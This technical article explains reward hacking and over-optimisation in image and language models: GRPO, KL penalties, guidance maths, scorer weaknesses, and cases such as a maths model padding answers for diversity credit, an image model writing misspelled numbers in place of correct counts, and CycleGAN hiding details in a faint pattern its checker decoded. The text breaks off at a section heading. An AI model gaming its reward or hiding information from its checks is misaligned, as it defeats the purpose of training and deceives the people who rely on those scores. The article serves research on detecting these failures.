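# Reward hacking and over-optimisation of diversity and faithfulness objectives in generative models

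## What is being optimised, and what counts as reward hacking

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce text, images or other media. Developers often train it further, or steer and filter its outputs, to improve an automatic score. These scores commonly measure how closely an output matches the request, or how much a set of outputs varies. Both are stand-ins for human judgment, and optimising hard enough for either can raise the score without giving people more of what they want, which researchers call reward hacking.

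In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The model began writing something resembling the requested number in the picture while drawing the wrong number of animals. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for correct answers to school maths problems and for variety among its answers. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text, which made its answers look less alike.

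In each case, the measurable score is the proxy reward. The true objective is what people want from the output, and researchers usually estimate it by asking human judges.

### What a model samples from, and how a score reaches it

Given a prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs and produces an output by drawing from it. A language model draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, over 50 steps in Black and colleagues' experiments, until a picture remains. The closely related flow-matching models also turn noise into an image step by step. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces some familiar failings of image models, such as wrong object counts and colours, to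 the original training goal, which is to make the training images probable and does not single out correct counts. Developers therefore use a score to shift the distribution, which they can do in several ways.

Reinforcement learning asks least of the score, because all it needs is a number for each finished output. The model becomes a "policy", each token or denoising step counts as a decision, and the reward arrives at the end. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, credits to the DeepSeekMath paper. It runs as follows:

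1. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt.
2. A scorer gives each output a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that output's "advantage".
4. An update to the model's parameters makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so, with a limit on how far one update can go.

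The group average replaces the critic, a second network that older methods used to estimate the expected reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so training without it takes less memory and compute.

Step 3 can exaggerate small differences in score. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.4. If they score 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, the best one still gets about 1.4, although the difference may be only noise in the scorer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward hacking in image models, reports that image scorers often give nearly equal scores within a group, and that this pushes training towards over-optimisation.

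If the scorer is itself a neural network, the model can be trained more directly than with reinforcement learning. Backpropagation computes how each small change in the image would change the score, and carries that information back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters. This gives a much less noisy training signal, but it is unavailable when the score is something like a file size or an exact match with the right answer. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) repeat a plausible hypothesis from earlier work that this method may also be easier to hack, because the optimiser can use the scorer's gradients to exploit its errors.

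Guidance adjusts the image during sampling without changing the model's parameters. Classifier guidance does this using the gradients of an image classifier. Classifier-free guidance, which modern text-to-image models depend on, makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them with a weight that pushes the result towards the prompt. Black and colleagues also tried guiding with an aesthetic scorer, on the single prompt "wolf". Guidance raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14, while reinforcement learning raised it to 6.63. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the retrained model.

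In activation steering, an operator adds a fixed vector to the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to push outputs towards a trait such as cheerfulness. The operator can keep increasing the vector's strength as long as the trait score rises.

Optimisation can also leave the model unchanged and search over its outputs or prompts instead. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Prompt search repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score well, and the same method works on program code that generates the prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one prompt edit raised the pass rate on an automatic judge's check of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's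 precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. No parameters changed, and nothing in the process had to represent the judge's weakness, because selecting for high scores is enough to steer a system towards its scorer's mistakes.

### Scores on single outputs and scores on sets

A faithfulness objective scores how well one output matches one request. For example, an object detector checks whether a picture contains four wolves, or a text reader compares the letters on a painted shop sign with those in the prompt. For simulated people, the request may be a persona, which describes someone the language model should imitate, and the score measures how well a reply fits that description. GRPO compares these scores within a group of outputs, but each raw score is independent of the other outputs in the group.

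Diversity, by contrast, can only be measured across a set of outputs. Chen and colleagues took a model trained on reward alone and asked it 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It answered Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. Tokyo is a perfectly good answer, so scoring each reply separately would miss the problem, which only appears when the replies are counted together. This concentration on a few types of output, when many would be valid, is called mode collapse. We should also expect it when a model is optimised for faithfulness alone, because a faithfulness score gives two different good answers no more credit than one good answer given twice.

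A diversity objective therefore scores a set. Usually it first turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and then measures how spread out the embeddings are. But the training algorithm still needs a number for each output, so the members of the set have to share the credit. One way is to ask what the set would lose without a given member:

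$$\text{credit}_i = D(S) - D(S \setminus \{x_i\})$$

Here $D$ is the diversity score, $S$ the whole set and $x_i$ the output being assessed. Chen et al. use a version of this leave-one-out rule. He et al. measure how far each image lies from its nearest neighbour in the group.

Under either rule, the credit a reply gets depends on the other replies in its group. Recommending Hanoi gets a lot of credit when the other three replies recommend Tokyo, and very little when they also recommend Hanoi. Because the credit depends only on distance, a reply can get it for being garbled as well as for containing a fresh idea. A quality gate therefore gives the diversity bonus only to outputs that pass a test of quality or correctness. The gate catches only the faults its test checks for, so a check on the final answer alone would have let the maths model's extra text through, because the answer was right.

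### Reward hacking, defined

Write $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy reward, $R$ for the true reward, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before optimisation. He and colleagues call a proxy hackable when

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R}).$$

In words, a policy that does as well as possible on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the untouched model did.

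The definition comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, but omits their condition that the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Without that condition, the exact negative of the true reward would count as a hackable proxy, even though nobody would choose it as a proxy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average vehicle speed as the proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but the optimised policy used its self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

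A mediocre result is not yet a hack, so the definition of reward hacking needs a threshold. The starting model is a practical choice because, if optimisation produces a worse result than that, the designer would have done better to leave the model alone.

Experiments can only approximate this definition, because training does not reach the exact optimum and nobody can observe the true reward directly. In He and colleagues' text-rendering experiment, the accuracy of the text in the images rose from 0.58 to 0.93 after 600 steps of GRPO. The images were also scored by five held-out evaluators, which are automatic measures of image quality and fit to the prompt that were not used in training. All five scores ended below the reference model's, and one of them, a predictor of human preference, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. These evaluators are also proxies, so their agreement does not prove that the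 images got worse. But the images also had blurry backgrounds and visible noise, which makes the result hard to call an improvement.

The formal definition is narrower than ordinary usage. Wahi's edited prompt left performance on the real task unchanged, and so not below the reference. The maths model padded its answers, but it may well have solved more problems than it did before training. Most people would call both reward hacking, and the term normally covers any way of raising the proxy that does not serve the true objective, or that damages it.

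### How over-optimisation differs

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. For example, human judges might rate a model's images 5 out of 10 before training, 7 after 500 steps, 6 after 1,000 and 4 after 2,000, while the proxy reward rises throughout. If the peak is at step 500, over-optimisation begins there. At step 1,000 the model is over-optimised but still better than the reference model, the one the developers started with. The formal definition of hacking requires the model to do worse than the reference model, which happens only when the rating drops below 5.

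In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, which made the true reward easy to compute, and found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores under reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of that distance, then declined.

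Aouad and colleagues also consider how much optimisation a given proxy can withstand. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons the proxy is based on, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The predicted form closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge.

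Image models show a similar pattern. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), scores on metrics outside the training reward rose at first with every method tested, then fell as training continued. Like many papers, *GRPO-Guard* (2025) uses "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. It describes the proxy and the true objective as aligned for only a short period of training.

The curve is common, but an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. Wahi gives a simple counterexample. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Other proxies lower the true reward from the first step of optimisation.

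### The KL penalty

The standard precaution is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

$$J_\beta(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\tilde{R}(x)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average proxy reward over outputs $x$ drawn from the model $\pi_\theta$, which has parameters $\theta$. The second is the KL penalty. To compute $D_{\text{KL}}$, take the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the trained model than under the reference model, then average over the trained model's outputs. An output that is now 100 times as probable adds about 4.6 to that average, weighted by how often it occurs. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is zero, the model is trained on the proxy reward alone, and when it is very high, the model hardly changes.

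*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied GRPO to flow-matching image models and compared training with and without the penalty. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, a test of object counts, positions and colours, but the version without the penalty scored lower on all five other measures. When the training reward was instead a predictor of human preference, removing the penalty left image quality about the same, but the variety of the images collapsed.

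The KL penalty also slows progress on the proxy. In He and colleagues' text-rendering task, accuracy after 600 steps was 0.86 with a small penalty and 0.92 without one. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, good or bad, so their own method uses it only on outputs whose scores look suspicious. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given KL distance.

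### What the failures look like

Faithfulness can fail through caricature, which exaggerates a subject's distinguishing features beyond anything in real examples, as when a persona's profession or ethnicity comes up in every sentence. It can also fail through incoherence, as when a simulated character shows the requested trait in one reply and contradicts it in the next. Images can contain artifacts such as noise, duplicated limbs or bent geometry, which Hong and colleagues found under every reward they trained on. Padding is material that raises the score but adds nothing, like the maths model's extra text. A closely related failure is false variety, where outputs are far apart by the diversity measure but don't differ in any way a reader or viewer would care about.

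None of these failures is proof of reward hacking by itself. A language model may caricature a persona when it is only prompted to play one, with no score involved, and image models drew the wrong number of objects before anyone trained them on counting. Attributing a failure to optimisation requires a comparison, ideally of the same model on the same prompts before and after training, or with the same score applied at several strengths.

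## Why maximising an attribute score exaggerates the attribute

A score for an attribute usually comes from a classifier trained to separate outputs that have the attribute from those that lack it. A high score means that an output is easy to distinguish from those without the attribute, which is different from being typical of those with it. Plenty of real malamutes could pass for huskies, for example, and a breed classifier will give photographs of them low malamute scores. An image model optimised for that score will instead draw malamutes that look least like any other breed. How much it exaggerates depends on the strength of the KL penalty and the shape of the score, and can be calculated exactly in an idealised setting.

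### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective $J_\beta$ from the previous section has a single best policy:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, an operation known as tilting. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) moves the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term:

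$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}}{\pi(x)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the target of reward training in image models.

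The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as the prior and the reward as the logarithm of the evidence. For an attribute $a$, the natural choice of evidence is $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that output $x$ has the attribute. Take $\tilde{R}(x) = \log p(a \mid x)$, a reference model that samples from the whole population $p(x)$, and $\beta = 1$. Then

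$$\pi^*(x) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x) \propto p(x \mid a),$$

which is exactly the distribution of real examples with the attribute. Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method on this fact, using a learned classifier as the reward to add new controls to an existing image model.

Maximising an attribute score avoids exaggerating the attribute only with a particular score, reference model and penalty. The optimum is proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, so setting $\beta$ below 1 counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two images are equally common in the population, and the classifier gives the first a 90% chance of showing a malamute and the second 45%. At $\beta = 1$ the first image becomes twice as probable as the second, which is correct. At $\beta = 1/2$ it becomes four times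 as probable, and at $\beta = 1/10$ about a thousand times.

Developers usually prompt the model for the attribute before rewarding it for showing the attribute, so they rarely start from the whole population. If the prompted model already samples $p(x \mid a)$ correctly, the optimum becomes $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$, which is too sharp for every finite $\beta$. But real models can show too little of the requested attribute, and some tilting may then correct the shortfall.

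### A worked example

Suppose $x$ measures how much nautical slang a person uses. Sailors follow $N(1,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Everyone else follows $N(-1,1)$, and the population has equal numbers of each. A perfect classifier gives a person with slang level $x$ the following odds of being a sailor:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{1 - p(a \mid x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = e^{2x}$$

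The logarithm of the odds is therefore $2x$.

Suppose a language model already imitates sailors perfectly, so its outputs follow $N(1,1)$, and we train it with the log-odds as the reward and $\beta = 1/2$. The tilt multiplies the density by $e^{4x}$, and the result is $N(5,1)$. A direct calculation gives the same answer. If training moves the mean to $m$, the average reward is $2m$ and the KL divergence is $(m-1)^2/2$. As $m$ increases, the reward grows at a constant rate of 2, while the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, grows at a rate of $(m-1)/2$. The objective therefore increases until $m = 5$.

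Only about 1 real sailor in 30,000 uses as much slang as the trained model's average output. The model was perfect before training and the classifier makes no errors, so optimisation causes all of the distortion. The classifier can recognise a sailor without the extra slang, since it gives the average real sailor an 88% chance of being one. At $x = 5$, that chance rises to 99.995%.

With many features, the same calculation produces something close to a caricature. If both groups have normally distributed features with the same spread and correlations, tilting by the log-odds multiplies every difference between the groups' averages by $1 + 1/\beta$. Features with the same average in both groups keep that average. At $\beta = 1/2$ the differences triple, so in the example the gap between sailors and everyone else grows from 2 to 6.

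The formula doesn't show whether readers would see the result as a caricature. It treats equal changes in nautical slang and sentence length alike, but readers would probably notice three times the usual gap in slang and might miss the same change in sentence length. Testing this would take human readers and a measured definition of caricature.

### Scores with and without a ceiling

Suppose the reward had been $\log p(a \mid x)$ instead of the log-odds. Both come from the same classifier and rank all outputs in the same order. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0. The average real sailor scores about $-0.13$, so more slang can add only about 0.13 to his score, whereas the log-odds rise by 2 for every further unit of slang, without limit. With the log-probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/2$, the peak of the distribution moves only from 1 to about 1.28. The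 average rises to 1.44, mostly because the model stops producing sailors who could be mistaken for landsmen.

The gap between the two rewards widens as the penalty weakens:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Most common slang level, log-odds reward | Most common slang level, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.17 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 1.28 |
| 1/10 | 21 | 1.68 |
| 1/100 | 201 | 2.46 |

Because the log-probability never becomes completely flat, the last column keeps rising as $\beta$ shrinks, though only about as fast as the logarithm of $1/\beta$. A pass/fail reward is flat above its threshold, so the average levels off. If the scorer gives 1 point for any $x$ above zero and nothing otherwise, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the result approaches $N(1,1)$ with the part below zero cut off, which has an average of 1.29.

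A score with no upper limit can also leave the objective without an optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) states the condition for avoiding this, that the average of $e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$ under the reference model must be finite. A reward with an upper limit always meets it. The log-odds reward in the sailor example meets it because the tails of a normal distribution shrink very quickly. If the tail of the slang distribution among sailors shrank only as $e^{-x}$, a reward of $2x$ would make the average infinite for every $\beta$ up to 2, and the model could improve its objective forever by using more slang.

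A classifier's raw output, before it is converted into a probability, is usually an estimate of the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Reward models trained on human preferences normally have no upper limit on their scores either.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out that tilting a language model by a pass/fail reward preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a correct answer and scores new answers by how much more probable that answer makes them, measured as a log-ratio. This score can favour one correct answer over another. In a toy problem with two equally good regions, GRPO with a KL penalty kept both, whereas self-distillation collapsed onto one at every penalty strength tried.

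### Guidance as a tilt applied during sampling

Guidance tries to apply the same kind of tilt without retraining the model. At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the gradient of $\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images after the addition of noise at level $t$. This gradient is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$:

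$$\nabla \log p_t(x) + \gamma\,\nabla \log p_t(a \mid x)$$

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that this amounts to an adversarial attack on the classifier, meaning a search for small changes to the image that fool it. That could explain why guided images did well on quality measures that themselves rely on classifiers. They removed the classifier with Bayes' rule, which turns its gradient into the difference between two gradients that a diffusion model can estimate:

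$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla \log p_t(x) + \gamma\,\nabla \log p_t(x \mid a)$$

One network supplies both terms, because training hides the label from it on a random share of the examples. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula gives ordinary sampling with the label, and above 1 it pushes the image further away from what the model would draw without one. (Some papers, including this one, use $w = \gamma - 1$ as the strength.)

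Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image with confidence, and FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. As $\gamma$ rose from 1 (no guidance) to 5, the Inception score climbed from 82 to 421. FID improved from 7.3 to 2.4 at $\gamma = 1.3$, then worsened to 21.5 at $\gamma = 5$. The strongly guided images also had saturated colours. This looks like the over-optimisation curve, with recognisability as the proxy reward, although FID is also an automatic measure and does not separate lost variety from lost quality. The guidance used no classifier gradient, so fooling a classifier cannot fully explain why the images got worse.

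### What guidance actually samples

At each noise level, the guided gradient is the gradient of $p_t(x)\,p_t(a \mid x)^\gamma$, which has the form of the tilted optimum with $\gamma = 1/\beta$. However, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that the finished images do not follow $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^\gamma$.

The trouble is that tilting a distribution and then adding noise differs from adding noise and then tilting. Guidance needs the first and uses the second. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) writes the two out for a noisy image $x_t$ that came from a clean image $x_0$:

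$$\text{needed: } p_t(x_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(a \mid x_0)^\gamma \mid x_t\big] \qquad \text{used: } p_t(x_t)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[p(a \mid x_0) \mid x_t\big]\Big)^\gamma$$

The correct factor averages the powers, whereas guidance takes the power of the average. Suppose every clean image is plainly a cat or a dog, and a certain noisy image is equally likely to have come from either. With $\gamma = 3$, the correct factor for "cat" is the average of $1^3$ and $0^3$, or 0.5, but guidance uses $0.5^3$, or 0.125. For a noisy image that could only have come from a cat, both factors are 1. Guidance therefore gives ambiguous noisy images too little weight and steers away from them too strongly.

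Chidambaram and colleagues work out the consequences in one dimension. In their first case, the two classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero. Every point in the target interval belongs to the class with certainty, so the intended tilt changes nothing at any strength. Yet as guidance grows, nearly all samples land near the edge of the interval farthest from the other class. A sample first overshoots the interval and then drifts back, reaching the outer edge too late in the process to move further in.

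Their second case has the same two normal distributions as the sailor example. With strong guidance, nearly all samples lie beyond $\sqrt{\gamma}/4$. This bound grows much faster than the peak of the intended distribution, which grows roughly as $\log \gamma$. The theorem holds only for large $\gamma$, but their equation for a sample's path also works at ordinary strengths. At $\gamma = 3$, the intended distribution is the one that the log-probability reward produced at $\beta = 1/2$, with a median of about 1.39. Solving the equation numerically gives guided samples a median of about 1.96, which only about 17% of real sailors exceed, so guidance exaggerates the attribute more than the tilt it is meant to apply.

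A third theorem concerns errors in the model's gradients. For any average error, however small, Chidambaram and colleagues construct a case in which strong enough guidance sends nearly every sample outside the range of real data. The errors in their construction are far out in the tails, which ordinary samples rarely reach but strongly guided samples pass through on their way to the edge. A low average error therefore does not guarantee safe results under strong guidance, though not every imperfect model will necessarily fail this way.

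Their experiments only partly fit the theory. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, strongly guided samples overshot and came back as predicted. On ImageNet they did not, even at a guidance strength of 25, which the researchers attribute to overlapping classes. However, pixel values left the valid range at strengths above 5, and the images started to look odd.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for the sampled distribution that holds beyond one dimension and two classes. The formula multiplies the intended distribution by a penalty on every image whose denoising path crosses regions where the gradients with and without the label disagree. The penalty vanishes at $\gamma = 1$. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) also found a mismatch between the intended and sampled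 distributions at every guidance strength tested in masked diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens instead of removing noise.

### Which variety disappears

In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) traced individual samples through the denoising process on simple one-dimensional data. Both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance bent the paths away from the decision boundary, where the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. When they used a weaker classifier with the same diffusion model and starting noise, many samples ended up in the wrong class. They argue that guidance works because the model learns the areas between classes poorly, so avoiding them makes the images cleaner. If so, avoiding those areas also makes the images less representative, since real examples exist there too.

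Guidance removes different kinds of variety at different stages of generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses prompts with several distinct kinds of valid answer, such as a flower that is usually red and sometimes yellow. Early on, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pulls every sample towards an exaggerated version of the overall average, which lies nearer to red. In the middle stage, each sample settles on a colour. Guidance does not block yellow, but few samples are still close enough to reach it. Near the end, guidance draws samples of the same colour together, so the red flowers come to resemble one another. Consistent with this analysis, tests on large image models found that strong early guidance reduced the overall variety of the images and strong late guidance reduced variation in fine detail.

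It is much harder to predict how much a particular model will exaggerate, because the theories give different answers under different assumptions. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) assume that the model is much cruder without a label than with one, and represent its unlabelled output by a single normal distribution. The implied attribute score then has no ceiling, and distinguishing features grow in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of its square root. If the unlabelled model in the sailor example produced $N(0,1)$ instead of the true mixture, guidance at $\gamma = 3$ would produce $N(3,1)$. At the other extreme, Jiang and Ma cite an analysis by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues in which the distortion disappears as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

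Pfrommer and colleagues also tested their predictions on the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B and other image models. Stronger guidance moved samples along the directions that distinguish each type of image, but had no net effect along random directions. They then chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, one version made up a growing share of the images. Their theory predicts that this will be the version the model generates when the starting noise is set to zero or close to it. It also predicts that the collapse has a limit, and some images of the other version did still appear even at high guidance strengths.

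## Image models trained to match their prompts

Even a perfectly accurate attribute score can distort a model's outputs if developers optimise it hard enough. The scorers used for text-to-image models also make mistakes, which training can exploit. Researchers rarely ask people whether the images got worse, so most of the evidence comes from training a model on one automatic score and checking its images with other automatic scores.

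### Scoring an image against its prompt

The simplest measure, CLIPScore, uses a model called CLIP to turn the picture and the prompt into embeddings in the same space. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. CLIPScore works for any prompt, but it makes only one comparison for the whole picture and often misses how the parts fit together. For example, a red cube beside a blue ball and a blue cube beside a red ball can get similar scores for the same prompt.

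*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks such details with an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises. Its 553 templated prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs", cover single objects, pairs, counts, colours, positions and pairs of objects with different colours. For counting prompts, the program counts the boxes detected with at least 90% confidence. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes. For colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and uses CLIP to choose among 11 colour names. An image passes only if every requested detail is right.

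On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time and CLIPScore 80%. The difference between the two metrics was largest for counting, at 22 percentage points. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The images came from two ordinary text-to-image models and a search of existing pictures, so GenEval may agree with annotators less often on images from a model trained to pass its test.

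The detector can also merge overlapping objects of the same type, often fails on clip art, and can count people but not their fingers. GenEval doesn't test for realism, so a misshapen sheep passes if the detector recognises it as a sheep.

The text-recognition programs that score lettering ignore everything else in the image, so a well-drawn shop sign and the same letters on a grey blur get equal scores.

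Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can check a wider range of prompts. In one method that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a language model breaks the prompt into small questions and a vision-language model answers them from the image. This method misses any fault that no question covers, and its answers are only as good as the vision-language model. Other scorers ask a single question, such as whether the image matches the prompt, and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.

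Developers also train image models to score well on predictors of human preference, such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, which are trained on people's choices between images. Each predictor combines beauty, realism and fit to the prompt into one score, so an attractive picture can score well even if it doesn't match part of the prompt.

### Two early cases

A faithfulness objective was already producing unintended solutions in 2017. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that turn aerial photographs into maps and maps into aerial photographs. The training data contained no matching pairs, so nothing could check directly whether a map fitted its photograph. Instead, training penalised the difference between a photograph $x$ and the result of converting it to a map and back:

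$$\| G(F(x)) - x \|$$

Here $F$ converts the photograph into a map and $G$ reconstructs the photograph from it. A map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof, so its visible content should not be enough to reconstruct the photograph perfectly. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

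The first network had encoded the missing details as a faint, fine-grained pattern in the map, and the second had learned to decode it. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the maps. Noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as far stronger noise, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise had little effect, which indicates that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

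The second network also became easier to manipulate during training, and the researchers needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make it produce a photograph of their choice. The second network served as the check on the first, but the two learned together, and both lowered their loss by using the hidden pattern.

The counting experiment by Black and colleagues shows that keeping the scorer fixed does not solve the problem. In their scorer, a vision-language model called LLaVA described the picture, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. After training, one picture contained eight turtles under the letters "sixx ttutttas". This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image changes how a vision model interprets the image. The scorer never compared the description with a count of the animals, so a wrong description could still earn a high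 reward.

The same scorer had a more ambiguous effect on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures matched their prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, which the prompts had not asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may show animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily than photographs. Only the second explanation would mean that training had exploited the scorer, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

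### One model trained on four rewards

These cases each involve one scorer. To compare several, Hong and colleagues trained the same image model, Janus-Pro, separately on four rewards:

- HPS, the preference predictor
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, and eight automatic scores were tracked. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered predicted human preference, aesthetic quality and a general measure of image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and fit to the prompt, and the model's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Three other scores, not used as rewards, showed no consistent improvement under any of the four rewards.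 The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

The images changed in ways consistent with these numbers. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that the scenes looked unreal, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested object, with less variety and realism. An object on a plain background is easy to recognise, but most photographs of objects do not look like that. An attribute classifier rewards exaggeration for the same reason, because it scores how recognisable an attribute is rather than how typical the image is.

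Artifacts appeared under all four rewards, including distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that the scorers were failing to penalise these artifacts. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one picture that people had labelled as containing artifacts and one without, and recorded which picture each scorer rated higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing would give 50%.

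| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and fit) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
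| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The existing scorers' accuracies ranged from 39% to 68%. Grounding DINO and ORM rarely gave the flawed picture the higher score, but they scored both pictures equally in more than 70% of pairs. GRPO gives equally scored images in a group the same advantage, so in those cases the reward does not discourage artifacts. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than the clean one, so training on them could favour artifacts.

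It is less clear that training caused the artifacts. Hong and colleagues found that none of the rewards meaningfully improved the artifact score during training. This shows that training failed to remove artifacts, but not that it added them.

### Adding a reward for clean images

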